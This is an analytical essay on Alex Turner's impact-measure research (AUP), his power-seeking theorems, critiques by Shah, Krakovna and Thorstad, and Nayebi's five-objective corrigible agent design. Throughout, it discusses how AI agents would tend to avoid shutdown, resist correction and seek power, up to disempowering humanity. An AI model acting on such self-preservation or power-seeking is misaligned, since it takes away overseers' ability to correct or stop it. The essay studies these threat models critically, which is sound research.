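The result about shutdown also depends on how the modeller represents the final states. In Pac-Man, if the last screen shows the final board, a player who dies early gives up thousands of other endings. Filan asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Turner answered that agents maximising average reward would not necessarily tend to stay alive. Both agreed that this made such agents a poor model of what to expect from smart agents, and Turner suggested looking at agents that discount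 the future slightly.

An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a small environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only one time in three. Turner explained the idea with a teleporter that can reach everywhere on Earth except one spot. Spending a step on upgrading the teleporter would give the agent more power, but for most destinations the agent should just teleport there immediately.

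### The arguments it rules out

Turner used the theory to reject bad arguments on both sides. Some people say it is anthropomorphic to expect an AI to try to take over the planet, because chimpanzees don't. He answered that chimpanzees aren't optimal, so their behaviour tells us little about optimal agents. Others say that the reward functions that favour a takeover have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen goal has zero probability of being one of them. This is wrong because, for any state an agent can reach, a set of reward functions with positive probability makes going there optimal.

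Others argue that clever animals gain resources and thrive, so a very clever AI must do the same. Turner objected that animals aren't optimal either, and that evolution has narrowed the range of goals they could have. The example with X, Y and Z is also a reason to doubt the "must", since going left is still optimal for a third of the goals.

This is progress on the abstract question, and it affected some people who already believed the conclusion. Turner told AXRP that a few alignment researchers had become suspicious of his model when they learned that optimal agents don't always tend to seek power. They had assumed that optimal agents always do, but the claim holds only under certain conditions.

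But Turner's answer about chimpanzees also limits what anyone can infer from his theorem, because trained AI systems aren't optimal either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, and that some reorderings of the rewards may be more likely in practice than others. They had not shown when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from anyone else. Turner said in 2021 that the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world risk. The philosopher David Thorstad later challenged the use of instrumental convergence in arguments for catastrophe, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In 2023 Turner added a note to his original post on the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it practically irrelevant to alignment.

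### Whether clearer concepts justify the work

Turner argued that his work on AUP had produced insights at an unusually high rate, though he didn't claim that any one result was necessary for solving alignment. Besides the theory of power, he mentioned the definition of impact as a change in what people can achieve. He also thought that repairing the AUP equation had taught him how incentives to gain power return when a designer is trying to keep them out. He had been astonished that preserving the ability to pursue one random goal could prevent side effects, which suggested to him that something was wrong with how researchers understood reinforcement learning environments.

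Barnett recognized that people can claim that almost any research reduces confusion, and he saw no particular reason why impact should come first. He worried about a motte and bailey, in which someone claims that impact research clears up confusion and then, when challenged, retreats to the safer claim that research in general is valuable. He answered that impact measures direct attention to avoiding catastrophes and that the field had made demonstrable progress.

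When Barnett wrote this, Turner replied that it was simply a fact that the research had cleared up confusion, but he was relying partly on work he had not yet published. The later paper on power-seeking gave readers something they could check, and it came directly out of the impact research. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that he had not understood why random auxiliary rewards should protect things people care about, and that he began studying small decision problems to find out.

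That history is a good defence of the work Turner had already done, but a weaker reason to do more, because once the theory of power exists, people can develop it without designing another penalty. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, spent May 2021 studying Turner's work and called the formalization of power-seeking a great example of deconfusion. In *Alex Turner’s Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, he also values AUP as deconfusion, but finds it less relevant to his own research. To support his claim of an unusually high rate of insight, Turner would need to compare it with what the same effort would have produced elsewhere, which he didn't do.

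The claim that impact research teaches people things has some independent support. One person who answered Turner's 2019 question, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, didn't think that impact measures broke the alignment problem into smaller parts, but was optimistic about studying them because doing so would show how the issues fit together. Relative reachability, for example, had made clear how much a description of the world must already reflect human values before a statistical measure of change means anything. This also clears up confusion, though it counts against the hope for a value-neutral measure.

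### Shah's objection to the informal solution

Turner counted conceptual AUP among the things the research had clarified. Shah was not sure it should be called a solution. He said that if "don't gain power" means power as people ordinarily judge it, then many other instructions, such as "be nice", "follow norms" and "do what I mean", are also conceptual solutions to alignment. Turner replied that his instruction had nothing to do with human values in particular. Shah thought the same was true of several of the others, and that penalising power would also require the AI to know something about people.

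Turner then argued that conceptual AUP replaces a hard question with the easier one of whether robustly penalising ordinary gains in power would prevent catastrophe. He thought this was worth asking because researchers can formalise many intuitions about power. Shah agreed that power was more likely than niceness to be definable without reference to humans. But Shah's earlier point, that an agent with perfect foresight never becomes more able to achieve its own goal, applied again once power was formally defined.

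POWER partly supports Turner. Its definition doesn't mention people, and because it averages over many goals, it can change from one state to the next even for a perfect planner. But it still depends on which reward functions go into the average. Shah liked the original AUP for a similar reason, since auxiliary rewards seemed to him a good proxy for power except in strange situations or when an agent was trying to game them. A superintelligent agent might well try to game them. Turner later clarified that he was defending only the informal idea, and that if it is correct, people should be only slightly more optimistic about implementing it in superintelligent agents.

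### Turner's credences

Turner ended the sequence with probabilities for its main claims:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility describes how people feel impacted | 95% |
| Conceptual AUP prevents catastrophe, if the catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 85% |
| Agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
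| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for subhuman agents in an extremely wide class of real tasks | 65% |
| For superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's own attainable utility works better than penalising gains in others | 65% |
| A simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |

The theorems fall well short of justifying the 75% figure. Turner noted that they cover only optimal policies in fully observable environments, and he relied on intuitive arguments for the rest.

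Multiplying 70% by 85% gives about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and conceptual AUP prevents catastrophe. Turner's overall confidence in conceptual AUP should be at least that high, since it might also work if the conjecture is false. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula exists, so even if the idea works, his numbers imply at most a 42% chance of such a formula. The 25% covers only whether designers could write down a safe goal, not whether training would produce an agent with that goal or whether every developer would use the formula.

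## How Turner and other researchers judged the work from 2021 to 2026

Within two years of finishing the sequence, Turner had become more doubtful about impact measures, and he later turned against parts of the theory of power-seeking. That theory had been his main example of how the research cleared up confusion, so these changes of mind affect both of his reasons for doing the research.

### Second thoughts in 2021 and 2022

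In September 2021, Turner told AXRP about two hopes he'd had for the research. The practical one was to keep a robot from breaking things while it works. The ambitious one, which now excited him less, was to give a powerful AI an imperfect goal and still get something good out of it without changing the world too much. Besides his old worry about competition, he now doubted the whole approach of giving an AI an objective to maximise. He thought that an agent that picks the best outcome it could bring about would avoid catastrophe under very few objectives, and that designers would probably struggle to find one of them. A penalty only changes the objective, so this doubt applies to AUP however good its equation is.

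Filan also asked Turner about an example from Krakovna's work, in which an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the door is open, doing nothing means that the vase breaks, so AUP penalises the agent for closing the door and saving the vase. Turner had chosen this comparison partly so that the penalty would reflect how people respond to the agent, for instance by switching it off. He acknowledged that the formula doesn't distinguish people's responses from the wind's effects, and he didn't know how to fix this without losing that benefit.

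In the thesis he submitted in June 2022, Turner (2022) still took his theorems to suggest that an agent would very probably resist correction, since most of the goals it could have conflict with people's. But when he looked back on his doctorate that year, he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" and wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He had found it more comfortable to prove well-defined theorems than to work out how the whole alignment problem fitted together.

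Early in 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope began developing shard theory, the idea that people and trained AI systems have many goals that become active in different situations, instead of one fixed goal. The theory gave Turner a new reason for optimism, and he noticed that he had promptly become more pessimistic about AUP and several other approaches without finding any specific new objection to them. He suspected that he had been clinging to them because he had nothing better. His loss of hope therefore adds little to the technical case against AUP, which still rests mainly on the objections that Armstrong, Krakovna and Shah had made by 2020.

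Krakovna agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from deconfusion, and said she had also moved on. But she asked why Turner regretted the work on power-seeking. Turner asked her to imagine someone saying, years later, that alignment might not have been solved without his deconfusion of power-seeking. He didn't find that believable, though he admitted that such a test can make good research look bad. Krakovna did find it plausible, because other researchers might use his formal theory to build systems without an incentive to seek power. She often sent the 2021 paper to machine learning researchers, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than the older informal arguments.

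Turner now applied a much stricter test than in 2020, when he had thought it was enough for the research to make people less confused.

### What reward does to a trained agent

Turner later added a warning to his 2020 post on why the research was worth doing. He said the post treats reward functions as specifying goals, a misconception that can seriously damage a reader's understanding of how AI works.

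He had explained the mistake in a 2022 essay about policy-gradient methods, the family of training algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest of these methods, the agent tries an action, receives a reward, and the algorithm then adjusts the agent's neural network:

change to the network = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

With a learning rate of 0.01, a reward of 2 moves the network by 0.02 in that direction and a reward of 0.5 moves it by 0.005. The reward sets the size of the adjustment, and nothing in the formula requires the agent to know about the reward or want it.

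Turner gives the example of a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens whatever led it to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, pressing it would make the robot more likely to do so again, but a robot that has come to care about rubbish has no reason to want that. Turner concluded that reward would probably not be the main thing a trained agent cares about.

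Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that this doesn't mean they will want reward. He compared it to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, though most people don't make that their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal square, and that square is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

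Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had changed his mind in a similar way but thought Turner stated the point far too strongly. Turner had said that any reasoning based on agents optimising reward was now suspect. Ngo replied that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner supposed, and that their arguments didn't necessarily depend on it.

Turner allowed for exceptions. He expected that a theoretical agent would pursue reward if it explicitly searched for the most rewarding plan, and he thought training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common. In 2025 he made a larger concession. He had argued that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen, but a language model could have them from the start, because it has already read a great deal about reward and training before reinforcement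 learning begins. He said the question was empirical.

One possible test of Turner's prediction that trained agents won't care much about reward is to teach a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, and then see which it does. If further training made models more likely to do what the grader rewards, that would count against the prediction. It wouldn't refute his account of what reward does during training, because the process he describes could also strengthen an interest in pleasing the grader.

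### Which parts of the 2020 case survive

Turner's correction most weakens the case for own-reward AUP. He had argued that an agent couldn't game this penalty because it measures the same ability the agent cares about. But if training produces an agent that cares about something other than its reward function, the agent could gain power for its own purposes without changing its ability to earn the task reward, which is what the penalty measures. The correction also removes much of the support for Turner's 75% credence that agents trained on arbitrary rewards would generally try to take over the world, because he had reasoned from which behavior is optimal under a reward function.

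The buffer theorem is still correct, but it covers fewer systems than a reader in 2020 might have assumed. It applies to an agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan, whereas a network trained on the same score may only have learned behaviors that scored well during training. If designers slowly raised such a network's allowance, it might not switch from one plan to the next as the theorem predicts.

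The SafeLife results don't depend on the agents' goals, because AUP served as a training signal. The definition of impact as a change in what people can achieve also still holds, because it describes people. In 2022 Turner still thought the sequence had got this definition right.

By October 2024, when he was working at Google DeepMind, Turner had another reason to think the work less relevant. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated games, but it came from language models, which pick up ordinary human concepts from text. He now found it quaint to worry that a robot might smash vases to clean a room faster. He found it hard to imagine a robot built on a language model knowing that its owner wanted a clean room and still taking the request so literally. He thought it might break vases by accident, because it failed to predict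 the effects of its movements.

AUP would not help much with such accidents, because an agent that doesn't foresee the broken vase won't foresee the lost ability either. But Turner's argument covers only misunderstandings. Someone who fully understands a request can still do harm while carrying it out if they care more about finishing the job than about what the other person would want.

### Power-seeking without optimal agents

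The 2021 theorem on power-seeking assumed optimal agents, which critics could fairly say nobody knows how to build. A year later, Turner and Tadepalli dropped this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They considered any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome. They call it retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting makes it favour the first set, rearranging that setting in some fixed way makes it favour the second. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, then at least n times as many arrangements favour the second set as favour the first.

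For example, suppose Pac-Man can die to a ghost now, or survive and end the game at a cherry or an apple. One player always picks the ending with the highest utility. Whenever that ending is death, swapping its utility with that of either the cherry or the apple makes the player survive, so at least twice as many arrangements of the utilities lead to survival as to death. The same holds for a player who always picks the ending with the lowest utility. A player who always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the utilities never changes what it does.

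The theorem also covers satisficers, as Turner formalises them, and some quantilizers. Shah had preferred these methods to own-reward AUP, but the theorem implies that they tend to seek power as well.

Turner and Tadepalli then asked whether training on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, would produce an agent that leaves the first room. DQN explores too poorly to leave it under any of the reward functions they considered, so changing the rewards can't retarget it. The first room contains only a key, but a better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If that algorithm produces an agent that stays for the key, training with the rewards for the two items swapped produces one that leaves for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently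 advanced ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

They reached this conclusion by reasoning about what each algorithm can find, without training any agents. They also pointed out that the result is no cause for concern if the AI shares people's interests or if its decisions are not retargetable. "Tend" also has a weak meaning here. A player who picks one of the three endings at random also counts as tending to seek power, because two of the endings require staying alive.

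Turner thought this paper was more likely to apply to real systems than the 2021 one, but he was uneasy about publicising it because he had come to think the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided. By October 2024 he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis but said the papers embodied a "brash, loud confusion", because they tacitly treated reward as the agent's goal. He sometimes imagined retracting the 2021 paper to stop it misleading people about what reinforcement learning produces.

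This weakens the argument from deconfusion. The theorems refute some bad arguments about optimal agents, as Turner had said in 2020, but by his own account they also encouraged people to assume that training produces such agents. Even specialists found it hard to say what the theorems implied. Krakovna apologised to Turner for summarising his result carelessly in a talk and asked how she should phrase it. He replied that it was difficult to say what practical conclusions about trained systems the result supported.

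### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, a philosopher, examined several of the power-seeking theorems, including the result on retargetable procedures, in his 2024 working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he concentrated on the 2021 theorem and asked whether it supports the argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity.

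Thorstad distinguishes three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that many will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. Only the third claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

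Thorstad argues that the theorem doesn't establish the third claim either. Its best-known consequence is that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down. That would explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and his co-authors conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but gave little argument for it. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent that wanted to keep its options open might have reason not to disempower people, since doing so would leave it fewer agents to interact with.

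Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all these states amount to being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

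The second possibility is more plausible, and it extends the problem Filan raised about Pac-Man's final screen. People who care about an outcome usually care about similar outcomes to a similar degree. But the theorem counts every way of shuffling rewards among states, including shuffles that give very different rewards to nearly identical states.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would have done with shuffled values doesn't matter to it. A defender could answer that designers make mistakes, so reward functions close to the intended one matter. But a designer's mistake is unlikely to resemble a random swap of two states' rewards, and the theorems don't establish which mistakes are likely. This problem also affects the result about retargetable procedures, which relies on the same kind of counting.

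Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that advanced systems won't be badly misaligned. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This supports Turner's point that language models understand what people mean, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do over a long task, because a system can describe the right action without taking it.

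### AUP as one objective among five

Some researchers still use AUP, but ask less of it. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, includes it in a design for a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Aran Nayebi, who works at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the agent five objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
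2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid impact, as measured by a version of AUP.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the objectives above it. The agent also can't observe the world completely, so the AUP term uses its beliefs:

penalty = average over auxiliary rewards of |expected value after doing nothing − expected value after acting|

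Suppose one of two auxiliary rewards is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to the switch working if the agent does nothing and 0.59 if it acts. If acting doesn't change the other auxiliary reward, the penalty is the average of 0.4 and 0, or 0.2. Unlike Turner's formula, this one compares expected rewards in the next state instead of the agent's long-run ability to earn them, though a designer can choose an auxiliary reward that measures that ability. Both formulas compare acting with doing nothing, so Krakovna's door example applies to this one too.

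Nayebi proves that in a game with one round, an agent that maximises this sum always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and incurs no AUP penalty. It pursues the task only after meeting these conditions. A second theorem allows for errors in planning and in learning the objectives, and limits the probability of a safety failure to a constant times the total error. Another extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves.

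Much of the safety comes from the first objective, which directly rewards waiting for a person, so AUP no longer has to separate useful plans from catastrophic ones by itself. The proofs also assume that the agent plans with the objectives its designers specified, or with close approximations of them. In the one-round theorem, the approximation must be close in every possible situation, including ones that never came up in training. That is a demanding requirement for a neural network, and Turner's doubts about inner alignment would apply to it.

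In October 2024, Turner wrote that the work on low impact had not yet mattered for advanced AI, but that it might one day help train language-model agents to check with their users before doing anything drastic. The agent would need an extra output estimating how well it could achieve various goals, so that AUP could detect large changes in that ability. He added that simply asking the agent to check in might be enough.
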